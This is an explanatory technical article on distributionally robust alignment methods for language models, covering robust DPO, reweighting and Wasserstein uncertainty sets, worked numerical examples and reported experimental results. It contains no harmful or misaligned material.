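# What robust alignment algorithms are robust to: prompts, annotators, reward functions, adversarial inputs and weights

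## What it means to train against the worst case

Alignment is the stage of training that turns a language model from a system that continues text into one that gives responses people want. Most alignment algorithms learn from a fixed collection of human judgements and aim for good results on average over that collection. Robust alignment algorithms aim for acceptable results in the worst case within a specified set of possibilities, called the uncertainty set (or, in some papers, the "ambiguity set"). The idea comes from operations research, where people have long had to choose stock levels or investments without knowing the odds.

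### Where the pipeline can go wrong

The standard alignment procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and human annotators mark the one they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights until its responses score well.

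Each object in this chain can be wrong in a different way. The prompts come from one population at one time, and later users differ from it. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lists geography, demography, language and changing social trends among the reasons. The pairs of responses come from one model, so annotators never judge responses that model would not have written. The labels come from people who may lack expertise, grow tired or hold conflicting opinions. The reward model is an estimate, and better labels would not make it certain, because many reward functions can explain the same observed behaviour (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*). Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can train them further. Some of the inputs the finished model receives come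 from people who are trying to make it fail.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Turning comparisons into a training signal requires some account of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

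where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the gap matters. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so no quantity of comparisons can reveal that constant. The model also assumes a single reward function for everyone. In a Bradley–Terry fit, two annotators with firm and opposite views are indistinguishable from one annotator who tosses a coin.

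Write $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one that the annotator rejected. Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The reinforcement learning phase then solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

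Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model from the first phase. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \log (P(z)/Q(z))$, which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $P$ puts probability where $Q$ puts little. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises departures from the reference model.

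According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the model's answers and keeps the model close to the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate. Keeping the model close is a rough form of robustness, because the fitted reward may be wrong far from its data. A robust algorithm must also specify which other rewards are possible, which the penalty does not do.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. For any reward function $r$, the objective above has an exact solution,

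$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Estimating $Z(x)$ is expensive. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, in which the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the margin,

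$$m_\theta(x, y_1, y_2) = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right),$$

which measures how much more strongly the model in training favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ than the reference model does. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(m_\theta(x, y_w, y_l))$ over the dataset. Minimising it trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no reinforcement learning loop.

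A gradient step on this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ for each comparison. That weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.73 at a margin of −1, so DPO gives the most weight to comparisons that the model currently orders wrongly. This is sensible as long as the labels are right. If an annotator recorded a comparison the wrong way round, a model that ranks the two responses correctly will have a negative margin on it, so the mislabeled comparison will get a large weight.

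### The min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises a loss at one nominal estimate, such as the dataset as it stands or the reward model as fitted. Robust training puts a set around the nominal and minimises the highest loss in that set:

$$\min_\theta \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} L(\theta, u), \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{u : D(u, \hat{u}) \le \rho\}.$$

The symbol $u$ stands for whatever object is in doubt, $\hat{u}$ for its nominal value, $D$ for a measure of distance and $\rho$ for the radius of the set. When the object in doubt is the distribution of the data, the problem becomes distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO:

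$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \,:\, D(Q, \hat{P}) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big].$$

Xu and colleagues define robust DPO by this formula, where $z$ is one labelled comparison, $\ell$ is its DPO loss, $\hat{P}$ is the distribution that weights every example in the dataset equally, and $Q$ is an alternative distribution.

The inner maximization holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches the set for the distribution on which the model does worst. The outer minimization changes the weights to lower the loss on that distribution, and then the search repeats, since a different distribution may now be the worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), calls the inner search "nature's subproblem" and credits the approach to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should hold when only the mean and variance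 of demand are known. Taking the maximum guards against not knowing which distribution the model will face, even when no one is hostile. It covers malice only where the set contains what a malicious person could do.

The formula hides three choices: which object varies, which distance measures the variation, and how large the radius is.

Even "the data" is several objects. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the distribution behind a preference dataset as a product of three factors,

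$$P(x, y_1, y_2, s) = P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(s \mid x, y_1, y_2),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and $-1$ if the annotator preferred $y_2$. A new population of users, with the same tastes but different questions, changes only the prompt factor $P(x)$. Careless annotation changes only the label factor, and so does a population with different tastes. The middle factor records which model wrote the responses. Jian and Yang leave it alone, on the ground that an offline dataset fixes the pairs in advance, though a mismatch can enter there too: Rafailov and colleagues recommend an extra round of training for the reference model when the pairs in a public dataset came from some other model.

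An algorithm can let one factor of the product vary or measure distance on the whole product. The second option is simpler, but a single radius then covers all three kinds of change, so the designer cannot specify how much of each to expect. The reward model, an attacker's inputs and the trained weights are not part of the product, so each needs its own set of allowed changes.

At least for the Wasserstein distance explained below, a radius of zero gives ordinary training on the sample average, while a radius as wide as the whole space of outcomes gives classical robust optimisation, in which only the single worst outcome counts (*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, 2018). A very large radius can mean ignoring the data. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result on investment portfolios in which, as the radius grows without limit, the robust choice is to divide the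 money equally among all available assets.

This also happens in DPO. If any label in the dataset might be reversed, the worst-case loss on a comparison is the larger of $-\log \sigma(m)$ and $-\log \sigma(-m)$, which is smallest when the margin $m$ is zero. The reference model has a margin of zero on every comparison, so it already minimizes this loss and training can't improve on it.

### Reweighting and transport

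The choice of distance matters as much as the radius, as a small example shows. The dataset has four comparisons, each for a different prompt, and a partly trained model has the margins below. In the last column, a quarter of the total weight is moved from the comparison with the lowest loss to the one with the highest.

| Prompt | Margin | DPO loss | Weight in the data | Weight after the shift |
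|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A spreadsheet formula | 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A travel plan | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A medicine dose | −1 | 1.31 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average loss | | | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Three common distances measure this kind of shift. Total variation is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event, and here it is 0.25. The KL divergence of the shifted weights from the original ones is 0.35. The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_z \hat{P}(z)\,(Q(z)/\hat{P}(z) - 1)^2$, is 0.5. Sets built from these distances around a finite dataset are reweighting sets, which can only change how much each example counts. So the average loss in the table cannot rise above 1.31, the loss on the medicine question, however large the radius.

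In its general form, total variation also allows the moved quarter of the weight to land on a comparison that appears nowhere in the data. Kuhn and colleagues observe that most of the literature rules this out by requiring the new distribution to stay on the old examples. KL and chi-squared need no such condition, because both are infinite whenever $Q$ gives weight to a point where $\hat{P}$ gives none. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) treats this restriction as a defect because it excludes too many relevant distributions.

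The Wasserstein distance removes the restriction. The standard picture, which Kuhn and colleagues also use, is of two piles of sand: the distance is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels. Formally,

$$W_p(Q, \hat{P}) = \Big( \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z, z') \sim \gamma}\big[d(z, z')^p\big] \Big)^{1/p},$$

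where $d$ is a distance between individual comparisons, $\gamma$ ranges over all plans that move the mass of $\hat{P}$ so as to produce $Q$, and the exponent $p$ sets how heavily long moves count. Sets built in this way are transport sets. Zhu and colleagues give the simplest contrast with KL: for two distributions that each sit on a single point, the KL divergence is infinite whenever the points differ, while the Wasserstein distance is just the distance between the points.

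In the example of the four comparisons with $p = 1$, suppose the medicine question, asked in a language that is rare in the training data, lies at distance 0.5 from the original, and the model's margin there is −3. Moving that example uses 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the radius and raises its loss from 1.31 to 3.05, which raises the average loss from 0.61 to 1.05. No reweighting set contains this shift at any radius.

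A transport set can also include changed labels, if $d$ assigns a finite distance to reversing one. Reversing a label raises the loss on that comparison by exactly its margin. Reversing the recipe's label therefore does the most damage, because the model is most confident there, and it raises the average loss by 2/4 = 0.5. The recipe was the example whose weight fell to zero in the table, so a model can be vulnerable on quite different examples depending on the distance.

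For a chi-squared set of radius $\rho$, which reweights the data, the worst-case loss is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\ell] + \sqrt{\rho\, \mathrm{Var}_{\hat{P}}[\ell]}$. The second term penalises a model whose losses are uneven across the data. For a Wasserstein set with $p=1$, which transports the data points, the bound is $\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\ell] + \rho\, \mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$, where $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ is the steepest rate at which the loss changes per unit of distance. This penalises a model whose loss changes sharply between neighbouring points. Robust methods are often implemented this way, as an ordinary loss plus a penalty, because searching over all distributions directly is infeasible and a mathematical dual often replaces the search with a computable term.

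Neither kind of set is better in general. Reweighting gives more weight to examples with high losses, and mislabelled examples tend to have high losses, so a set designed for shifts in the population can amplify labelling errors. Kuhn and colleagues describe an opposite of DRO that optimises for the best distribution in the set and gives less weight to surprising data. It recovers many of the estimators that statisticians use against outliers, which are also called robust.

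Transport sets have a different weakness, the distance $d$. Zhu and colleagues stress that this distance is a modelling choice, not a numerical detail, and Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that it may not match what people regard as similar. For example, "Can I take this with food?" and "Can I take this with alcohol?" differ by one word. If a transport set moves the first prompt to the second but leaves the preferred response unchanged, training then rewards the wrong answer.

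### A bad population and a bad request

All of these sets contain distributions, and the loss under a distribution is still an average. Classical robust optimisation instead minimises $\max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \ell(z; \theta)$, the loss on the single worst input in a set $\mathcal{Z}$. Kuhn and colleagues present DRO partly as a remedy for this approach, which treats every outcome in the set alike and can be too conservative to use.

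For language models, the gap between the worst population and the worst single request can be very large. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in every 10,000, a reweighting set with a total variation radius of 0.01 can add at most one percentage point of weight to those requests, so the worst population in the set gets a dangerous answer about 1 per cent of the time. Someone who knows one of the bad requests gets a dangerous answer every time. A developer worried about a change of customers can reasonably focus on the 1 per cent, but one worried about attackers has to consider the single request, which no modest shift in the population will represent.

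One kind of transport set lies between the two. If $p$ goes to infinity, the Wasserstein radius stops being a total budget, under which one example may travel far while the others stay put, and becomes a limit on how far each example may travel. The worst case is then

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{z \,:\, d(z, z_i) \le \rho} \ell(z; \theta),$$

the average, over the $n$ training examples $z_i$, of the worst loss in each one's neighbourhood. This is the form that connects DRO to adversarial training, in which developers alter each training input so as to make the model fail and then train on the altered version. It still averages over examples, but it no longer averages within a neighbourhood.

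### What the guarantee says

Suppose that training ends with weights $\theta$, and let $Q^*$ be the distribution that the model really meets in use. By the definition of a maximum,

$$\text{if } Q^* \in \mathcal{U}, \text{ then } \; \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(z; \theta)] \le \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

Training against the worst case guarantees only an upper bound on the loss, and hence a lower bound on performance, provided that the truth lies in the set. The mathematics does not establish that condition, which Jian and Yang explicitly assume.

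A worst-case loss is an upper limit only for the populations it was computed over. Among all populations within total variation 0.25 of the data, the highest average loss is 0.91. A population in which 40 per cent of the questions concern medicine doses, with the rest spread evenly over the other three prompts, is inside that set and has a loss of 0.75. If the share of dose questions rises to 80 per cent, the population is outside the set and its loss is 1.13, which exceeds 0.91.

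Real users send prompts that appear in no dataset, so a KL set around a finite dataset can never contain the true distribution. The theory avoids this problem by centering the set on the wider population the dataset came from, and Xu and colleagues then treat the dataset as an estimate of that population. The guarantee therefore also depends on having enough data for a good estimate.

Membership in the set is not enough, because the ceiling applies to the training loss, which measures agreement with recorded preferences rather than harm. If the annotators systematically preferred confident errors, a small set centred on their labels will not include the correct preferences. Dong lists such labels among the limits of robust DPO, along with a loss of average usefulness when the set is too conservative. The computed maximum also has to be close to the true one. For large neural networks the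 inner search is approximate, and if it misses the worst member of the set, the loss it returns is too low to serve as a ceiling.

A claim that an alignment method is robust is therefore incomplete until it names the set. Published methods take the worst case over five kinds of object:

1. the distribution of the data, whether the prompts alone or the comparisons as a whole;
2. the annotations, which may be mistaken or may come from people who disagree;
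3. the reward function, which developers can only estimate;
4. the inputs that the model receives in use, when an adversary chooses them;
5. the weights, which someone may change after training.

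## Shifts in the prompts and in the training data as a whole

Some methods that guard against shifts in the data need only a small change to ordinary training, because they search for the worst-case distribution within each minibatch, the small random sample used to compute one update.

### Reweighting each batch

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, built reweighting sets from total variation and used them in reward estimation, reinforcement learning and DPO. For the reward model, the objective is

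$$\min_\phi \; \max_{Q \,:\, \mathrm{TV}(Q, \hat{P}) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim Q}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

One update has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ comparisons at random and compute the loss $\ell_i$ of each.
2. Find the weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that make $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ as large as possible. The weights must be nonnegative, sum to one and satisfy $\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |q_i - 1/n| \le \rho$.
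3. Hold these weights fixed and take a gradient step that lowers $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$.

Mandal and colleagues use a general convex solver for the second step, though the solution can easily be found by hand. It moves a total weight of $\rho$ from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the single comparison with the highest loss.

For example, suppose a batch has ten prompts with losses 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Each starts with a weight of 0.1, and the mean loss is 0.55. A radius of 0.2 is enough to remove the two easiest prompts, which lowers the total by 0.01 + 0.02, and to add their weight to the hardest, which raises it by 0.2. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.72. In general,

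$$\max_q \sum_i q_i \ell_i = \rho\, \ell_{\max} + (1-\rho)\, \bar{\ell}_{\text{top}},$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest loss in the batch and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{top}}$ is the average loss over the hardest $1 - \rho$ of it. This holds until all the weight sits on one comparison.

With radius $\rho$ and batch size $n$, the hardest comparison gets a weight of $\rho + 1/n$, which stays above $\rho$ however large the batch is. At a radius of 0.4 and a batch size of 16, a single comparison gets 46 per cent of the weight in the update. If its label is wrong, the error dominates the update, which is why methods for noisy labels often give high-loss pairs less weight.

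Searching for the worst case within each batch also protects rare prompts much less than the formula implies. If one comparison in 10,000 has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the worst-case loss over the whole dataset at a radius of 0.2 is about 0.2. But a random batch of 16 contains the hard comparison only about once in 625 draws, and the other batches have nothing to reweight. The worst-case loss computed batch by batch therefore averages about 0.0004. Mandal and colleagues prove that the gap between the dataset and batch values is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. For $n = 16$ that is 0.42 before any constants, which is too loose to be useful for small batches.

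In the reinforcement learning phase, the set contains distributions over prompts alone, because the model in training writes new responses:

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{Q \,:\, \mathrm{TV}(Q, \hat{P}) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q,\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The model answers every prompt in the batch, and the prompts whose answers have the lowest penalised reward get more weight. Mandal and colleagues analyse a version that uses natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the model's parameters affect its output probabilities. In their experiments they instead use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers commonly use for language models, and reweight its rewards.

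Comparisons can't reveal the constant in each prompt's rewards, which causes a difficulty in this phase that the other two don't have. The constant is harmless in ordinary RLHF because it doesn't affect which response is best, but in the robust version it helps determine which prompts are worst. Suppose a reward model gives answers to coding questions scores between 4 and 6 and answers to history questions scores between −1 and 1. Subtracting 5 from every coding score would leave its ranking of answers to each question unchanged, but the history questions would no longer stand out as the worst prompts. A robust policy optimiser may therefore concentrate on history because of an arbitrary feature of the fit.

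Robust DPO avoids this difficulty because its loss contains only differences between responses to the same prompt. The method follows the same three steps as reward estimation, with the DPO loss in place of the reward model's loss.

For the DPO version and for reward estimation, Mandal and colleagues prove that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ in the robust loss takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, each using roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many comparisons in total. These proofs assume reward models that are linear in fixed features and policies of a similarly simple form. For neural networks, Mandal and colleagues expect convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer help but a better solution may exist.

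### Results on other datasets

Mandal and colleagues trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2B, on Unified-Feedback, a pool of public preference data. They measured how often the models ranked pairs of responses correctly. The test sets HHH Alignment (pairs that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), MT Bench (pairs from conversations) and RewardBench (a broad test for reward models) come from outside the training data. The table shows the percentage of pairs Gemma ranked correctly after training on 400,000 comparisons.

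| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

For the reward model, the best radius added 0.6 points to the average, but the standard errors of the two averages are 0.4 and 0.5, so the overall gain could be noise. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose more, from 66.8 to 71.4 per cent. Mandal and colleagues break down a single run further, and most of the reasoning gain in that run came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 47.7 to 61.7 per cent. They say they do not know why robust training should help with reasoning. Accuracy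 on the hard chat questions fell from 45.0 to 42.5 per cent, and accuracy on safety questions barely changed. With Mistral, the ordinary reward model had the best average, at 79.3 against 78.8 for a radius of 0.2.

Robust DPO did better, and the gains were larger on Mistral. A radius of 0.4 raised accuracy on HHH Alignment from 75.5 to 80.6 and on MT Bench from 67.7 to 72.1. Accuracy also rose on Unified-Feedback, the source of the training data, which makes the result hard to interpret. Ordinary training already aims to minimize the average loss on that distribution, so protection against other distributions should not help there and might lower accuracy. A single pass over the data may have left ordinary DPO undertrained, and the extra weight on difficult pairs may have made robust DPO learn faster. If so, longer ordinary training would also have produced part of the improvement on the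 other datasets.

The PPO results are weaker. On Gemma, a radius of 0.1 raised HHH Alignment from 66.9 to 68.1 and MT Bench from 59.9 to 61.6, and the other radii scored within one point of ordinary PPO. On Mistral, HHH Alignment rose from 42.1 to 57.4, but the ordinary PPO run had evidently gone wrong, since guessing on pairs would score about 50.

The best radius was 0.2 for the reward model, and for DPO it was 0.4 on one test and 0.8 on another. In these experiments the radius is a setting to tune, like a learning rate, and doesn't measure how far the test prompts are from the training prompts. Tuning it requires either some data from the new distribution or a guess about it.

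### Exponential weights

Xu and colleagues defined the uncertainty set around the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels. They developed two versions of DPO, one with a set defined by KL divergence and one with a set defined by Wasserstein distance.

For the KL version, let the dataset have $n$ comparisons with losses $\ell_i$, and let $p_i$ be the new weights. The inner problem is to maximise $\sum_i p_i \ell_i$ subject to $\sum_i p_i \log(n p_i) \le \rho$ and $\sum_i p_i = 1$. Attach a multiplier $\lambda > 0$ to the first constraint and $\mu$ to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

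$$\ell_i - \lambda\big(\log(n p_i) + 1\big) - \mu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

The worst-case weight of a comparison thus grows exponentially with its loss. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. The weights are nearly equal when $\lambda$ is high, and lowering it concentrates them on the largest losses. The radius determines the exact value of $\lambda$.

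In the example of ten prompts, a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to a radius of 0.15 and a worst-case loss of 0.70. That is close to the 0.72 from total variation, but the weights look quite different:

| Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
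| KL, radius 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Total variation gives no weight to the easiest prompts and triples the weight of one prompt. The KL weights rise smoothly with difficulty, so if a batch has several hard prompts, they all get extra weight.

In practice, Xu and colleagues fix the temperature $\tau$ instead of solving for $\lambda$. This is convenient, but the radius then changes during training. If all the losses in the example halve, a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to a radius of only 0.04. Some of their temperatures are also very low. At $\tau = 0.005$, a comparison whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight, so a few comparisons can dominate a batch even when all the losses are similar.

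### From moving examples to penalising gradients

A Wasserstein set is harder to search, because examples can move anywhere. Duality replaces the search over distributions with a problem that has one new variable:

$$\max_{Q \,:\, W_p(Q, \hat{P}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z;\theta)] = \min_{\eta \ge 0} \left\{ \eta \rho^p + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max_z \big[ \ell(z;\theta) - \eta\, d(z, z_i)^p \big] \right\}.$$

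The number $\eta$ is the penalty per unit of transport. For a given $\eta$, each example moves independently to the point that maximises the rise in loss minus the penalty for the move. The minimisation then finds the $\eta$ at which the moves fit the budget.

For a language model, even the maximum for one example is a search over all texts. So Xu and colleagues use an approximation for small radii with $p = 2$. If example $z_i$ moves by a small vector $\delta_i$, its loss rises by about $\nabla_z \ell(z_i) \cdot \delta_i$. The budget requires $\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2 \le \rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most damaging choice moves each example along its own gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's length. The loss to minimise becomes

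$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i;\theta) + \rho \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\|^2}.$$

Suppose two comparisons have gradients of length 3 and 1, and the radius is 0.1. The first moves 0.134 and the second 0.045, and the average loss rises by 0.22. Training can lower this penalty by making the loss less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, especially where it is most sensitive. The theorem that Xu and colleagues rely on covers radii that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows. For a large fixed shift, the linear estimate of the loss can be very inaccurate.

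Gradients require continuous inputs, but tokens are integers, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts its tokens. A small step away from a word's embedding usually lands on a vector that belongs to no word, so the penalty makes the model smoother around the training texts but does not directly represent new sentences. Some methods that address several threats at once train on perturbed prompt embeddings.

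The code also approximates the theory by replacing the square root, which is unstable when each processor handles only a few comparisons. Xu and colleagues instead add $\rho \|\nabla_z \ell\|^2$ to each loss. They justify this as an upper bound, which holds only when the average squared gradient is at least 1. The penalty also requires a second gradient computation at every update, and they left the Wasserstein version out of their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model because of the extra computation.

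### How much data robust DPO needs

Xu and colleagues also bound the distance between the weights learned from $n$ comparisons and the weights that the same robust objective would give with unlimited data. The bound is a constant times $n^{-1/4}$ for both versions of robust DPO, while their bound for ordinary DPO is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons for robust DPO, compared with four times as many for ordinary DPO.

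The proof assumes a log-linear policy,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y')}},$$

in which $\psi$ is a known list of features and training adjusts only their coefficients $\theta$. It also assumes that under every distribution in the set, the two responses in a pair differ enough in every direction of the feature space. Otherwise the comparisons leave some coefficients undetermined. Xu and colleagues describe this second assumption as moderately restrictive, and it gets stronger as the radius grows, since more distributions have to satisfy it.

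Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, found a gap in this proof. The proof bounds the estimation error for one fixed choice of weights and then applies that bound to the learned weights, where it may not hold because they depend on the data. Sahu and Wells repair the argument with a bound that holds for all weights at once. Under stronger technical conditions, they also prove a faster rate, with a squared error of order $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. This corresponds to the ordinary $n^{-1/2}$ rate for the error itself. They report that the same technique gives the faster rate for both versions of robust DPO, so the slow rate seems to come from the method of proof rather than from robustness.

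Their own algorithm works online. In each round the current model writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward function scores them. The update then uses squared error to fit the change in the model's log-probabilities to the difference between the two scores. The robust version puts a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set around these fresh samples. Unlike a fixed dataset, the samples come from the current model, and using score differences removes the arbitrary constant that causes problems for robust PPO. But the algorithm assumes that errors in the given reward function's scores average to zero, so a consistent bias in those scores could make the updates wrong. Sahu and Wells report that it outperformed earlier robust and ordinary methods on tests that include two from Xu and colleagues.

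### What robust DPO achieved

Two of the three experiments by Xu and colleagues change the preferences but not the kind of prompt. In the first, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on comparisons that mostly favoured text expressing fear, with a little weight on anger. They then scored the models with mixtures that gave anger more weight. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and worsened steadily as anger gained weight, while both robust versions stayed roughly level.

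The second experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and ArmoRM, a reward model that gives separate scores for qualities such as honesty, coherence and complexity. Xu and colleagues generated labels from an equal mixture of two qualities and tested on five measures, three of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat ordinary DPO on all five.

For the third, they labelled responses with ArmoRM's overall score and tested the models on a public set of benchmarks. At all three model sizes, the robust versions beat ordinary DPO on a benchmark that tests how well models follow explicit instructions. At 8 billion parameters, the KL version raised accuracy on that benchmark from 62 to 75 per cent, and at a slightly lower temperature it raised accuracy on hard mathematics from 3 to 24 per cent. But accuracy on multistep reasoning problems fell from 44 per cent to between 34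 and 36 per cent.

Ordinary DPO left the 8-billion-parameter model with a lower mathematics score than the 1-billion-parameter model, which got 7 or 8 per cent at similar stages of training. The larger model had probably lost ability during DPO, and KL DPO may have avoided that loss without teaching anything that transfers to mathematics. The comparison does not include the models' scores before preference training, which would settle this.

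### Reweighting within a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the same tools to parts of a response. It divides each response that the model writes during training into as many as eight spans, cutting where the model gave a token a probability below 5 per cent, since such tokens often begin a new step in the reasoning. A KL or chi-squared set then shifts weight towards the spans with the highest loss, so a difficult step in a long and otherwise routine solution gets more of the update.

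Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 73.2 per cent with the token-level method without robustness and 78.7 per cent with its chi-squared robust version. On a Spanish translation of those problems, the gain was only 0.8 points with chi-squared and 1.6 with the KL version. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 18.0 per cent to 22.4 with chi-squared and 18.8 with KL. Each result comes from one training run. The gain was largest on the test closest to the training data and among the smallest when the language changed, which suggests that the method improved the learning of mathematics more than it protected against new kinds of prompt. The method's uncertainty set reweights passages in answers to the training prompts, so it contains no new prompts.

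### Prompts that the data lack

Suppose a company collects preferences about cooking and travel and later offers its model to people with legal questions. Reweighting the dataset cannot add legal questions to it, however large the radius of the reweighting set. If the dataset has three legal questions, reweighting can make them count for a third of the loss, but with so few examples the model may memorise them instead of learning the subject.

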